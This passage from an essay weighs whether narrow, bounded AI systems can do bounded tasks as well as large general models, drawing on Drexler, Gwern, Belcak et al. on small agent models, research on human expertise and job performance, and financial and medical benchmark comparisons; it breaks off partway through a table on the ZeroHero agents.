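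The writer Gwern Branwen raises a different objection to bounded systems in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*. Gwern argues that "tool" AIs, which only compute answers for people to act on, will be less intelligent, less efficient and less valuable than "agent" AIs, which act on their own and learn how to learn. The reason given is that every problem is ultimately a problem of choosing actions. For instance, a tool that reads medical scans has to work with the scans it gets, whereas an agent could order another when the first is unclear. If Gwern is right, buyers will prefer systems that act with few limits over bounded tools.

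The prediction about agents has largely come true in the market. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, an online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, points out that AI laboratories are trying to build agents because their users want them. But an agent can have a bounded task. In a 2018 talk, also called *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler said that many services would be agents, starting with self-driving cars. A car that plans its own route and reacts to traffic is an agent, but its task ends when the passenger gets out.

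Gwern's argument is therefore strong against tools that never act and much weaker against bounded services. It is still relevant to how much capability those services need. An agent that works alone for a week has to notice and correct its own mistakes, which is harder than answering one question, even if both jobs have a clear end.

### Drexler's reconsideration

In the same talk, someone asked Drexler whether a system with both general learning and universal competence would be more useful than a system with only one of the two. He doubted that training a system on everything was a coherent idea, and thought no single reward could cover organic chemistry, ancient Greek and controlling tennis-playing robots.

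Drexler's report did not foresee that developers could get many kinds of competence from one pretraining run. Learning chemistry and learning Greek both make a model better at predicting text, so pretraining can teach it both, although it won't learn to swing a racket this way.

Drexler revisited the report in July 2023, a few months after the release of GPT-4. He had expected specialised systems to provide specialised services, but language models, a single general technology, could translate, summarise, write code and answer medical questions. He conceded that this significantly weakened, but did not refute, his argument that a single general agent would be more complicated to build than a collection of services. General agents also looked easier to develop than he had thought.

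He still believed that his overall account fitted what was happening. Developers were adapting general models to particular roles through fine-tuning and through prompts, the written instructions a model receives with each request. This made the models cheaper and more reliable in those roles. He concluded that generality makes specialisation easier.

The revised position still concerns bounded tasks but no longer assumes that each task gets a system built from scratch. Premises 1 and 2 are unchanged, but premise 3 now depends on how one counts the resources used to build the general model. The revision also brings Drexler closer to those who think that adapting large general models takes the fewest resources to produce narrow skill.

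### Small models inside agents

*Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* (Belcak et al., 2025) turns the argument into an engineering proposal for software agents, in which a language model works through a job in many steps, often using tools such as a database or a search engine. The paper cites a survey that found more than half of large IT enterprises already used AI agents. Most agents send every step to the same large general model, even though many steps are narrow and repetitive, such as extracting data from a document.

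They define a small language model as one that fits on a common consumer device and answers fast enough to serve one user's agent. In 2025 that meant most models with fewer than 10 billion parameters. They make three claims about such models:

- They are already powerful enough for the language work in agents.
- They suit agents better than large models do.
- They are necessarily cheaper for the vast majority of the calls that agents make to a language model.

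Belcak and colleagues support the first claim mainly with test results published by the developers of small models. They report, for example, that the SmolLM2 family, whose largest model has 1.7 billion parameters, matches 70-billion-parameter models from two years earlier. That roughly fortyfold reduction in size cuts the compute needed per token by about the same factor, which supports the part of premise 3 about falling costs. But matching an older model on standard tests doesn't establish that a small model is good enough for any particular job.

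The second claim is partly about predictability. When an agent's language model calls a tool, ordinary code has to read the model's output, and that code fails if the format is wrong. A general model can produce many formats and occasionally uses an unexpected one. Developers can fine-tune a small model to use only the right format in a few hours on one or a few graphics chips.

For the third claim, they estimate that serving a model with 70 to 175 billion parameters takes 10 to 30 times as much time, energy and computation as serving one with 7 billion. They took this range from a survey and several web articles rather than measuring it. It is plausible because a model needs about two operations per parameter per token, so the larger models need 10 to 25 times the computation. The small model's advantage shrinks if the large model uses only some of its parameters for each token. A large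 model that used 20 billion per token would need about three times the computation of the small one.

Belcak and colleagues also estimated how many calls small models could take over in three open-source agent frameworks. MetaGPT imitates a software company, with separate agents acting as product manager, architect and engineer. Open Operator automates workflows, and Cradle operates ordinary computer programs by looking at the screen and simulating a user's clicks. The last two columns below show how much each framework would save if all large-model calls cost the same and small-model calls were 10 or 30 times cheaper.

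| Framework | Calls a small model could handle | Saving at 10 times cheaper | Saving at 30 times cheaper |
|---|---|---|---|
| MetaGPT | 60% | 54% | 58% |
| Open Operator | 40% | 36% | 39% |
| Cradle | 70% | 63% | 68% |

The percentages of calls are judgements. For each framework, Belcak and colleagues listed the uses of language models, decided which were routine enough for a specialised small model, and estimated the share of calls these made up. For MetaGPT, they assigned standard code and template-based documents to small models, and architectural reasoning and debugging to large ones. They don't report counting actual calls or testing a small model in place of a large one.

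Even if the percentages are right, the savings in the table are probably too high, because hard calls tend to use more tokens than easy ones. The large model would also remain the main expense. For MetaGPT, with small models at a tenth of the price, the 40% of calls that still went to the large model would account for 87% of the remaining bill. The system also depends on sending each call to the right model and on small errors not building up over many steps.

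Belcak and colleagues propose converting an existing agent to use small models by first recording the calls it makes to its large model. After removing private information, a developer would group similar calls into tasks, choose a small model for each task and fine-tune it on the recorded examples. Between 10,000 and 100,000 examples are usually enough. A company with a million support messages a day would collect 100,000 in under three hours. Since the examples contain the large model's answers, the small model learns from a large one that somebody has already paid to train.

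They address what they call the most popular objection, that a large model will always beat a small one of the same generation at any language task, however narrow. The scaling laws seem to imply this. They reply that those laws assume a fixed design, while small models can do better with designs of their own, and that the laws don't account for fine-tuning. They add that a small model can reason for longer with the same computing power, and that a well-designed agent breaks its work into steps so simple that a deeper understanding of language adds little.

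A developer could also fine-tune the large model or let it reason for longer, so this answer doesn't show that the small model would perform better. But Belcak and colleagues need only show that the small model is reliable enough. They say that fine-tuning can bring a small model to "the desired level of reliability", and if that level is fixed, a large model's extra reliability has little value. Their case therefore depends on whether premise 2 is true.

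Belcak and colleagues are less confident about a second objection, that large models may be cheaper because so many customers share them. A provider can keep the chips for a popular general model busy all day, while those for a specialised model may often sit idle. Sorting a million support messages a day would keep one A100 chip busy for about six hours. If the company paid for that chip around the clock, each message would cost four times as much as on a fully used chip. A cost advantage of 10 to 30 times would fall to between 2.5 and 7.5 times, before counting the salaries of the people who maintain the system. Belcak and colleagues say this question is still unsettled, which is hard to reconcile with their claim that small models are "necessarily" more economical.

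Belcak and colleagues also accept that the industry may stay with large models out of inertia, having already spent heavily on data centres to serve them. They work at Nvidia, although they state that the views are their own. Nvidia sells chips for both data centres and home computers, so it isn't clear whether large or small models would benefit it more, but some of the small models and software they recommend are Nvidia products.

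### Compatibility with a growing frontier

The argument is consistent with the most capable systems continuing to grow and getting no cheaper to develop. If the compute used to train frontier models keeps growing fivefold a year, it will be 125 times as large in three years, but a company whose system already sends enough messages to the right department can keep using that system.

Drexler expected AI research to speed up as AI took over more of it, and he set no limit on the resources AI development might use. In 2023 he added that greater capability tends to increase demand, so more copies of AI systems run and use more resources in total. Belcak and colleagues would keep large models for the calls that small ones can't handle, and some customers would presumably pay for better large models. Mathematicians looking for new theorems could accept all three premises about sorting messages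 and still pay for the largest system available.

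## What the comparison with specialised professionals shows

An intuitive argument for bounded systems compares them with human professionals. Surgeons, mechanics and translators become good at their jobs by training in one field, with brains that don't grow during their careers. A surgeon doesn't need unlimited intelligence to be trusted with an operation. If people can do demanding work with specialised training and limited intelligence, perhaps software can too.

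*Bigger AI models aren't always better*, a Newsweek newsletter from November (Mills, 2026), describes a version of this argument from Shane Eleniak, chief product officer of the broadband technology company Calix. Eleniak compared choosing an AI model to hiring a mechanic. The customer can pick a very able generalist who has the manuals or someone who has trained to fix that particular fault, and for reasoning problems Eleniak wants the specialist. Calix has a commercial interest in this view, since it has released a language model for communications companies and plans to introduce a set of narrower ones in 2027. The newsletter reports no test of these models against a large general one.

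The comparison combines three claims that need separate tests: that fixed hardware can support expert skill, that experts are narrow, and that more ability adds nothing beyond some level.

### How much people learn from how little text

Human professionals show that a brain of fixed size can support expert skill. But a trained AI model is also fixed in size. People disagree about how large the model has to be and how much training it needs, and the human brain, though fixed in size, could still be a very large machine by the standards of today's computers.

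People need far less language than large language models are trained on. Children hear 2 to 7 million words a year and fewer than 100 million by the age of 13, according to *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (Warstadt, Mueller and colleagues, 2025). *The Holistic Storage of Verb+Up Phrases in Text-based and Audio-based Language Models* (2026) puts the total for a college-aged person at about 350 million. Meta trained Llama 2 on over 4,000 times as many words. *Towards Developmentally Plausible Rewards* (2025) puts the figure for more recent large models at about 10 trillion words, or 100,000 times what a 12-year-old has heard.

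These counts aren't quite comparable, because a child may hear the word "cup" while holding one, but a language model receives only text. Sight can't fully explain the gap in the counts, though. *Findings of the Second BabyLM Challenge* (2024) points out that blind children learn language largely without difficulty.

The BabyLM Challenge is a contest to train the best language model on no more than 100 million words, or 10 million in a harder version. The best entry in the first round beat Llama 2 on the contest's tests, which covered grammar and language understanding. So with present methods, developers can get much more out of a small amount of text than they usually do. However, learning grammar is very different from learning dentistry. *Baby Scale* (2026) describes models trained on transcripts of what individual children heard between the ages of 6 and 36 months. With more data, these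 models improved acceptably at grammar, but they gained less on meaning and knowledge of the world than models trained on synthetic text.

The scaling laws also suggest that ordinary pretraining would do badly with only as many words as a child encounters. The corrected Chinchilla formula predicts that a model trained on 100 million words, seeing each once, would have a loss of about 4.0 even with unlimited parameters, about twice Chinchilla's 1.97. This estimate is rough because the formula comes from experiments with far more text, and training on the same words repeatedly would lower the loss.

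Frank (2026), in *Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning*, offers a possible explanation for the gap. In his model, each word is a bucket that fills a little whenever the child hears it. The odds that a child says a given word grow with age according to

Odds ∝ age^κ

If κ (kappa) is 1, each hearing adds the same amount, and if it is greater than 1, later hearings add more. Frank fitted the model to parents' reports on 1,841 children learning English, Norwegian or Japanese, and got values of κ between 10.6 and 13.3. At 10.6, a child with a one-in-a-thousand chance of saying a certain word at 12 months would have about a 60% chance at 24 months. With κ at 1, the chance would rise only to two in a thousand.

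Frank then trained copies of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, on up to 24 million words of speech to children, roughly what a three-year-old has heard. For these models κ stayed near 1. Unlike the children, the models didn't get more from each new word than from the last, even with the same kind of input.

This evidence comes from fitting curves to parents' reports, so it doesn't establish why children's word learning speeds up. Their memory and processing speed improve as they grow, and they also use words they already know to work out new ones. The human example shows that efficient learning is possible, but not how to build it into a machine. Until someone works that out, a company that wants an AI dentist has to train it with existing methods.

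### The schooling underneath the specialism

Experts are narrow in the sense that their skill belongs to a field. In *Domain General Models of Expertise*, the psychologists Hambrick, Burgoyne and Oswald (2019) define expertise as a person's objective level of performance in one domain, measured by that domain's own tasks. In chess, for example, a researcher can measure it by showing players a position and seeing which move they choose. A high score on this task is not evidence of an unrelated skill, such as repairing a gearbox.

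But a narrow skill can depend on a broad education. A dentist reads, does arithmetic, calms frightened patients and understands what "it only hurts when I drink something cold" means. Dental school teaches little of this. If someone has taken in 350 million words by college age, they have averaged about 17.5 million a year over 20 years. Five years of dental school at the same rate would add about 88 million, a fifth of the new dentist's total.

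Frank's results suggest that the other four fifths may make the last fifth faster to learn. He attributes the children's acceleration partly to their learning how to learn. He studied only children up to age three, so extending this to dental students is speculative, but students who already know chemistry and can read a textbook probably learn faster as a result.

A general education followed by a specialism looks a lot like pretraining followed by fine-tuning. The comparison therefore supports the view that developers should get narrow skill from large general models at least as much as the view that small systems are enough by themselves. It can't settle which view is right, because the fact that a child has to learn to talk before learning dentistry doesn't prove that a program for reading dental X-rays must learn language first.

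### Whether more ability stops helping

Psychologists have spent decades comparing people's scores on tests of general cognitive ability with their job performance. They report the result as a correlation, called a validity, where 0 means the scores don't help predict performance and 1 means they predict it perfectly.

For years the standard figure for the correlation between cognitive ability and job performance was 0.51, from a 1998 review by Schmidt and Hunter. Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting meta-analytic estimates of validity in personnel selection*, argued that this was much too high because of a mistaken correction. When an employer hires only high scorers, the people hired have similar scores, so the correlation is weaker among them than it would be among all applicants. Researchers adjust for this by raising the figure. They had based the size of the adjustment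 on studies that tested applicants before hiring, then applied it to every study. But about 80% of the studies tested existing employees, most of whom had been hired in other ways, so their scores were much less alike.

The group's follow-up, *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings* (2023), sets the old and new figures side by side.

| What the employer measures | Validity, 1998 | Validity, 2022 |
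|---|---|---|
| Structured interview | 0.51 | 0.42 |
| Test of job knowledge | 0.48 | 0.40 |
| Sample of the work | 0.54 | 0.33 |
| General cognitive ability | 0.51 | 0.31 |
| Years of job experience | 0.18 | 0.07 |

Some personnel psychologists reject the revision because they think it leaves out adjustments that the data need. But newer data point to an even lower figure. *A Contemporary Look at the Relationship Between General Cognitive Ability and Job Performance* (2023) combined 153 samples from this century, covering 40,740 people, and found a correlation of 0.22. The square of the correlation is the share of the variation in performance that the scores account for. It has dropped from 26% with the 1998 figure to 10% with the 2022 figure and 5% with the newest.

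This supports the professional analogy in one respect. The measures at the top of the table are mostly specific to the job, so an employer learns more by asking a mechanic about engines than by setting an intelligence test. Sackett and colleagues add that tests of job knowledge and samples of the work don't suit jobs that people learn after being hired.

A low correlation doesn't mean that ability stops mattering above some level, because ability could have a small effect throughout the range. Finding a threshold requires looking at the shape of the relationship. *Ability-performance relationships in education and employment settings* (Arneson, Sackett and Beatty, 2011) examined this in four large data sets. One covered more than 150,000 students entering 110 American colleges, and another more than 5,000 soldiers whom the Army assessed on their jobs, according to the Association for Psychological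 Science's *Can Aptitude Tests Really Predict Your Performance?*. In all four, higher scores went with better performance throughout the range, and the link was often stronger at the top than at the bottom. Only the Army data concerned work, since the other three data sets were about students' grades.

*Intellectual Precocity* (Lubinski and Benbow, 2021) covers an even higher range of ability. It describes more than 2,300 participants in the Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth who took the SAT, an American college entrance exam, by the age of 13 and scored in the top 1%. Over 25 years later, those in the top quarter of this group were more likely than those in the bottom quarter to have a doctorate, a patent, a scientific or literary publication, or an income in the top 5%. In a separate group of 320 who had been in the top 1 in 10,000 for mathematical or verbal reasoning, 44% had doctorates,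 compared with under 2% of the general population, and 15% had patents, compared with about 1%. Lubinski and Benbow conclude that there is no threshold beyond which greater ability stops predicting greater accomplishment.

Some evidence points the other way. Keuschnigg, van de Rijt and Bol (2023), in *The plateauing of cognitive ability among top earners*, studied 59,000 Swedish men who had taken a test for military service. Average ability rose with pay up to about €60,000 a year and then levelled off, and the top 1% of earners scored slightly worse than those just below them. But the study measured how clever high earners are, not whether cleverness helps people do their jobs. Inheritance, luck and connections could fill the best-paid jobs with people of middling ability even if abler people would do them better. *Notes on the shape of the ability earnings relation* finds instead that the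 relationship between ability and earnings gets steeper near the top.

So the claim that more ability adds nothing is probably false for people, if it means that performance stops improving. But defenders of bounded systems need only claim that the improvement isn't worth paying for once a worker meets the required standard, and these studies hardly test that. Lubinski and Benbow explain that a study can detect differences within the top 1% only if its outcomes are rare or have high ceilings. Such outcomes are a sensible way to look for a threshold, but choosing them selects for open-ended achievements such as patents and publications. A dental filling, by contrast, either holds or fails, and the patient may not benefit from a dentist who scores 20 points higher on an intelligence test.

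These numbers are also hard to apply to AI. They describe differences between people, who all have human brains, while one AI model may have used a thousand times as much training compute as another. The 5% figure doesn't imply that a much smaller model would do a job nearly as well.

### Why people specialise, and what copying changes

Adam Smith's pin factory is the classic example of specialisation. According to *Division of Labor*, an encyclopedia article, a worker alone could make no more than 20 pins a day, but ten workers who divided the job into eighteen operations could make over 48,000. Each worker's output rose 240-fold with no new technology. Part of the gain came from wasting less time between operations. Software would gain little from this, because it can switch from sorting messages to translating them almost instantly. Another part came from making each worker's task simpler,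 which may still help software because a simpler task may need a smaller model.

A more basic reason for specialisation is the time it takes to learn. Becker and Murphy (1992) argue that workers usually get more out of their time when they concentrate on a narrower range of skills. Someone who spent six years studying dentistry and six more studying law could practise only one of them at any moment, so half the training would always go unused. This problem largely doesn't apply to software, because a developer can train a model in both fields once and run a thousand copies, with some reading X-rays while others read contracts.

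The economist David Ricardo's idea of comparative advantage is that it can make sense to leave a task to someone who is worse at it. A surgeon who types faster than any secretary should still hire one, because typing takes time away from surgery. But if the surgeon were a program, the hospital could run a second copy to do the typing, and would need a worse typist only if that copy cost too much to run. Copying a model's parameters is nearly free, but every copy in use occupies chips. When chips are scarce or expensive, a hospital still has reason to give the typing to a small model and save the large one for surgery.

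One of the main reasons people settle for a good-enough professional is that the best one has no free appointments. Copying also weakens this reason. The economist Sherwin Rosen gave the example of a surgeon who is 10% more successful than colleagues at saving lives. Most people would pay more than 10% extra for that surgeon, according to *The Economics of Superstars*, a summary of his argument. But few can have the operation, because one surgeon can treat only so many patients. The phonograph removed this limit for singers. The Minneapolis Fed's *Perfectly competitive superstars* explains that before the phonograph, the local singing star might be the best a town would ever hear, and afterwards everyone could listen to Enrico Caruso. If the best medical AI costs a few dollars more per diagnosis than an adequate one, many patients will want the best, and hospitals may have trouble justifying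 anything less.

Specialists also have to coordinate. Becker and Murphy argue that the cost of coordinating specialists and the amount of general knowledge available limit the division of labour more often than the size of the market, which Smith thought was the limit. Programs exchange messages much faster than people do, which should make coordination easier, but each handover can still lose information. A general model that does the whole job avoids handovers, and copying gives small systems no advantage in this respect.

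### An argument that machines should specialise more than people

El-Mhamdi, Hoang and Tighanimine (2025) argue in *A case for specialisation in non-human entities* that specialisation suits machines better than it suits people. They explain why they find each of the usual arguments against specialisation weak when the specialist is an algorithm.

One objection to specialised work is that repeating one small task all day causes workers boredom, stress and a loss of purpose. El-Mhamdi and colleagues reply that people cannot wrong algorithms, so the objection doesn't apply to software. If that is right, it removes an objection to specialised software but doesn't give a reason to prefer it.

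Economists have also found good reasons for a company to do many things itself. Contracts with suppliers can be hard to write, and products are often worth more when they work together, as with a phone and its operating system. El-Mhamdi and colleagues respond that integration concentrates market power and spreads failures. The foreign hackers who broke into Microsoft's cloud in 2023 may have endangered all its customers, not only the institutions they targeted. However, these are harms to society, and a buyer who finds an integrated product cheaper may not consider them.

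The statistical argument is the most relevant to AI. According to Stein's paradox, someone estimating three or more unrelated quantities can do better by combining the data than by estimating each one separately. Pulling all the estimates slightly towards a common value reduces the total error on average. El-Mhamdi and colleagues suggest that this may partly explain why models improve when they learn from varied data. They find the argument compelling but point out that it ignores the cost of computation, and that a bigger pool of data gives attackers more places to hide false examples. They do not mention that the guarantee covers only the total error. The estimate of any single quantity may get worse, so a company with only one task is not guaranteed to benefit.

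Their reply about computation is less convincing. They offer no measurements and don't address the possibility that one shared system needs less computation than many separate ones, which Ngo also raised in his objection to Drexler.

They also give security and engineering reasons for building specialised systems. Models with more parameters are harder to protect against leaks of private data and poisoned training examples. Engineers can test a part that does one job far more thoroughly than one that does everything, and can deny it access to anything it doesn't need. Their example is SHA-256, a function that computes a short fingerprint of a file. Because it does only that, researchers have been able to study it for decades, and nearly all complex software now relies on it.

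The problem is their definition of "specialised". They call a system general if outside users can ask it to do many different tasks, and specialised if it offers only a few. By that definition, as they acknowledge, a specialised system may contain trillions of parameters. A company could put the largest model in the world behind a form that only sorts support messages, and the system would count as specialised. Much of the engineering case would still hold, since the company could restrict the model's access and test it on that one job. But the warning about parameters would apply in full, and the company would have saved no computation. Their argument is mostly for limiting what a system is allowed to do, which leaves open how capable it has to be.

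The same is true of their own medical comparison. They criticise the European Union's AI Act for restricting some specialised systems more than general ones, which they liken to letting a general practitioner operate on eyes more freely than an ophthalmologist. This is a fair point about permission, but it works against them as a guide to training, because ophthalmologists study general medicine before they specialise.

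El-Mhamdi and colleagues concede that many tasks are extremely hard to specify, including drafting emails and translation, which was Drexler's favourite example of a bounded service. Nobody can write down exactly what makes a translation correct, so a buyer may not know whether a system is good enough. They propose specifying who decides and how. A constitution, for example, can set out how people make and change laws even though no law can state the right sentence for every crime.

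### How far the comparison holds

The comparison with professionals is most useful for deciding when to stop improving a system. A patient who is happy with a dentist has no reason to look for a cleverer one. But the comparison is a bad guide to the resources needed to build an adequate system, because it leaves out the dentist's schooling and assumes a way of learning that nobody yet knows how to reproduce.

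The comparison also makes the standard for adequate work look more permanent than it is. A dentist with the skills and tools of 1850 could not find work today, because patients expect X-rays and reliable anaesthetics. Dentists met the higher standard through better equipment and more knowledge, without needing bigger brains.

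## The case that narrow skill comes cheapest from large general models

A small system for a bounded task can get its skill from a much larger one. People who hold this view accept that a company doesn't need a frontier model to sort its support messages. They argue that the cheapest way to get the small system is to start with a large general model that somebody has already trained, then fine-tune it, shrink it, or train a small model on its outputs.

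Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025), in *On the creation of narrow AI*, observe that the best AI systems in any one field are also fairly good at everything else, and that developers usually make a specialised model by fine-tuning a general one. Fine-tuning is popular, but it could still be more expensive than training a small system directly.

### Reasons for starting with a general model

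The best-known argument is Richard Sutton's *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), which describes a recurring pattern in 70 years of AI research. Researchers build their own knowledge of a subject into a program, which helps at first. Progress then stalls, and a rival approach overtakes them by using search or learning with far more computation. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat programs that contained expert knowledge of words and phonemes. In chess and Go, large-scale search beat programs that relied on human understanding of the game. Sutton argues that this happens because computation keeps getting cheaper, while researchers tend to plan as if the amount available were fixed.

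But most of Sutton's examples are narrow systems. The machine that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 could only play chess. Sutton argues for general methods, which a developer can apply to a single task. His argument supports general models only if pretraining on all kinds of text is the best use of computation even for someone who wants only one skill.

Large general models may be the cheapest source of narrow skill because what a model learns from one task can help it with another. *Intensive Care as One Big Sequence Modeling Problem* (2024) attributes the success of general models to subtasks that different tasks share. Sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, often kills, so a model that has learned to predict sepsis has learned something useful for predicting death. A model that sorts support messages has to understand sentences like "I never said it didn't arrive". The company's own messages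 may contain few of these, but a general model has been trained on many from other sources.

A large general model can also be cheaper than a specialised one, but only if many users share its cost. Suppose a general model costs $100 million to train, and a specialised model of similar quality on one task costs $3 million. If 20 companies share the cost of the general model, each pays $5 million, which is more than the specialised model costs. If 1,000 companies share it, each pays $100,000 plus the cost of fine-tuning.

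### BloombergGPT and the medical exams

The financial data company Bloomberg trained its own model, with 50 billion parameters, on 569 billion tokens (Wu, İrsoy and colleagues, 2023, *BloombergGPT*). About half the text was financial, including news, company filings and press releases, and the rest was general. By the formula 6 × parameters × tokens, training took about 1.7 × 10^23 FLOP, twice as much as the smallest Llama 2. *FinGPT* (2023) puts the cost at $2.67 million.

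BloombergGPT did well against older general models. It beat BLOOM, which has 176 billion parameters, on all five public financial tests for which both had scores. GPT-4 was a stronger rival. OpenAI released it in March 2023, the month the BloombergGPT paper appeared. In *Are ChatGPT and GPT-4 General-Purpose Solvers for Financial Text Analytics?*, Li, Chan and colleagues (2023) tested GPT-4 on financial tasks with at most 20 worked examples in the prompt and no fine-tuning. They compared its scores with BloombergGPT's published scores and those of small models that other researchers had trained for each task. The scores below are out of 100.

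| Task | GPT-4 | BloombergGPT | Small specialised model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging sentiment in financial news and posts | 88.1 | 75.1 | 87.1 |
| Classifying headlines about commodities | 86.0 | 82.2 | 95.4 |
| Finding names in financial agreements | 56.7 | 60.8 | 82.7 |
| Identifying relationships in company filings | 46.9 | not tested | 56.3 |
| Answering a series of questions about financial data | 76.5 | 43.4 | 61.2 |

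GPT-4 and BloombergGPT shared five tests, the four in the table and one more on sentiment, and GPT-4 won four of them. Li and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 may have won because it was larger, so the result doesn't separate the benefit of generality from the benefit of size.

The small models did best at classifying headlines, finding names and identifying relationships, all tasks with a fixed set of labels. Most of them were fine-tuned versions of general language models with a few hundred million parameters or fewer. The one that found names was instead a conditional random field, an older statistical method that labels each word partly based on its neighbours, and it was built without a large model. It scored 82.7 after training on similar financial agreements, compared with GPT-4's 56.7, which is a large gap even though the test had just 98 items. But its skill was extremely narrow, and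 it scored only 17.2 when trained on ordinary news.

In medicine, Nori, Lee and colleagues (2023) asked *Can Generalist Foundation Models Outcompete Special-Purpose Tuning?* They compared GPT-4 with Med-PaLM 2, a version of Google's general model PaLM 2 that Google had fine-tuned on medical questions. Their prompting method, Medprompt, has three steps:

1. Find the five practice questions most similar to the test question, and put them in the prompt with explanations that GPT-4 wrote earlier.
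2. Have GPT-4 reason step by step to an answer.
3. Repeat this five times with the answer choices in a different order, and take the most common answer.

With Medprompt, GPT-4 scored 90.2% on MedQA, a set of questions in the style of the American medical licensing exam, while Med-PaLM 2 scored 86.5%. GPT-4 outscored Med-PaLM 2 on eight of the nine tests and tied it on the other. But with a simpler prompt containing five examples, GPT-4 scored only 81.4% on MedQA. It trailed Med-PaLM 2 on seven of the nine tests, tied it on one, and led on one by a tenth of a point.

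The general model also relied on task-specific data, since Medprompt took its examples from practice questions for the same tests. Both competitors were large general models, so the comparison was between prompting and fine-tuning. Nearly all of Nori's group worked at Microsoft, which sold access to GPT-4. The group cautioned that multiple-choice exams are a poor guide to performance in a hospital.

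Earlier that year, *Do We Still Need Clinical Language Models?* (2023) had reported contrary results on hospital text. Specialised models with 345 million parameters substantially outperformed much larger general models that received only examples in a prompt, even when the specialised models were fine-tuned on a limited number of labelled examples.

### Newer tests in medicine

Medical training often improves a general model. *Medmarks* (Warner, Grandhi and colleagues, 2026) tested 61 models and gave each a win rate based on how often it beat the others. On tests with checkable answers, medical training raised the win rate of Google's Gemma 3 from 0.321 to 0.378 for the 4-billion-parameter version and from 0.461 to 0.502 for the 27-billion-parameter version.

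That gain can be smaller than the advantage of a newer or better general model. Qwen3 4B Thinking, a general reasoning model with 4 billion parameters, had a win rate of 0.483, far above that of the medical Gemma of the same size. *Medical Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2026) found a similar pattern. Two medical models scored 17% and 20% higher than the general models they came from, but Qwen3-8B, which had no extra medical training, had the best average score.

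Some researchers found no benefit from specialising:

- In *Domain-Specific Jargon in Large Language Models* (2026), a medical version of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model understood medical jargon less well than the general version, and was more overconfident about it.
- *Evaluation of Medical Vision Language Models HuluMed and MedGemma* (2026) used photographs of wounds that the models had not seen before. ChatGPT scored 72.5% and Claude 62.1%, both ahead of the medical models, and medical training did not improve Gemma 3.
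- *CareMedEval dataset* (2025) tested how well models could criticise medical research papers. Only one of its comparisons between a general and a specialised model showed a significant difference.

*BRIDGE* (2025) also found that most medical models did worse than their general counterparts. It partly attributes this to developers building many of them on outdated general models and training them mainly on journal articles, which read very differently from patient records. The poor results may therefore be due more to how developers made these models than to specialisation itself.

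Specialized models do sometimes beat general ones. Baichuan-M3, a medical version of a 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, scored 0.568 to the original's 0.516 on Medmarks' open-ended tests and nearly matched it on those with checkable answers. It also cost noticeably less to run, because the original wrote much longer reasoning. In *From Small to Large* (2026), the 27-billion-parameter medical Gemma outscored two larger general models, Llama 4 and Mistral Large 3.

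The specialised medical tool OpenEvidence came first in *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (2026), where experts judged answers to questions from medical practice. Whether such tools outperform general models is still in dispute. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) cites one paper reporting that general models beat them on medical benchmarks, and another arguing that limited benchmarks weaken that conclusion. A hospital may not have to choose between the two types, since Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Specialist Models Still Matter*, got better results on three clinical tasks by combining them than by using either alone.

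Most of the specialised models in these tests began as general ones. When one of them wins, that is evidence for fine-tuning a general model, but it doesn't show that the general model is unnecessary. Testing that would require experiments in which the narrow system is trained from scratch.

### Learning a skill from narrow data alone

Michaud and colleagues ran such an experiment on an artificial task. A network receives a string of 64 ones and zeros and must classify the number of ones at certain positions as odd or even. It isn't given the positions, so it must learn them from examples with correct answers.

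Michaud and colleagues used four basic skills, each involving a different set of four positions in a string, and a combined skill involving all sixteen. Extra digits at the start of the string indicated which skill the example required. They trained 40 networks on the combined skill alone, and none learned it within 2 billion examples. Of another 40 trained on an equal mixture of all five skills, 27 learned the combined skill within the same limit, typically in under 200 million examples, although it made up only a fifth of their training examples.

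The combined skill is hard to learn directly because partial progress doesn't improve accuracy. A network that has found 15 of the 16 positions still gets half the answers wrong, since the missing digit changes the result half the time, so training provides almost no signal that the network is close. There are also about 490 trillion ways to choose 16 positions out of 64, but only 635,376 ways to choose four. A network that already has the basic skills only needs to combine four results.

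Michaud and colleagues call the task "fairly contrived" and don't know how common such strong effects are in practice. They point out that a self-driving car doesn't need to train on a broad collection of text. The networks in their experiment didn't need very broad data either, only the four component skills. A developer who knew which simpler skills a job depends on could teach only those. Nobody has a list of those skills for dentistry or customer support, and training on everything is a wasteful way to make sure none are missed.

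One way to get a narrow skill out of a general model is pruning, which removes parts of the trained network and then trains the rest a little more to repair the damage. Michaud and colleagues compared pruning with distillation and with training from scratch, first on recognising handwritten even digits, with a target of 97% accuracy. Pruning a general digit recogniser usually reached the target with less data and a smaller network. The other methods could not reach it consistently with fewer than 25 neurons in the network's hidden layers.

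Michaud and colleagues then tried to make a language model that only had to predict Python code. Pruning Llama-3.2-1B, which has about a billion parameters, again took much less data than distilling a new model from a larger Llama or training one from scratch. These comparisons leave out the cost of training the original Llama, so they apply to someone who can get a general model for free. The researchers call the result tentative because they did not tune the settings for each method.

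After moderate retraining, a model with random parts removed did about as well as one with the parts least relevant to Python removed. The model's Python skill doesn't seem to be in one place where a developer could cleanly extract it.

Michaud and colleagues leave open whether a general model is a large collection of separate skills or relies on a single unified method of thinking. In the first case, developers should be able to extract one skill and get a small system that is just as good at it. In the second, a narrow system as strong as the general one may be hard to make.

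### Small agents trained from scratch

Ronen Eldan and Yuanzhi Li showed in *TinyStories* (2023) that language models with fewer than 10 million parameters could write coherent short stories. They used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to write the training stories in language simple enough for a child of three or four.

In *ZeroHero*, Sorokin, Volovikova and colleagues (2026) extended this approach to agents. They trained separate models for three simulated environments: Crafter, a survival game with 22 achievements; WebShop, where the agent searches for and buys a product; and a set of household tasks with incomplete instructions, so the agent has to ask questions.

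Each agent started with random parameters. A larger language model first attempted the task many times, and the agent learned to imitate its successful attempts. The agent then practised on its own using reinforcement learning, which rewarded success. In some runs it also kept training on the larger model's language, which helped in Crafter and WebShop but hurt performance in the household tasks. The table shows the better version for each environment.

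| Environment | Agent's parameters | Larger model's parameters | Agent's result | Larger model's result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crafter | 5 million | 27 billion | 15.4 achievements | 12 achievements |
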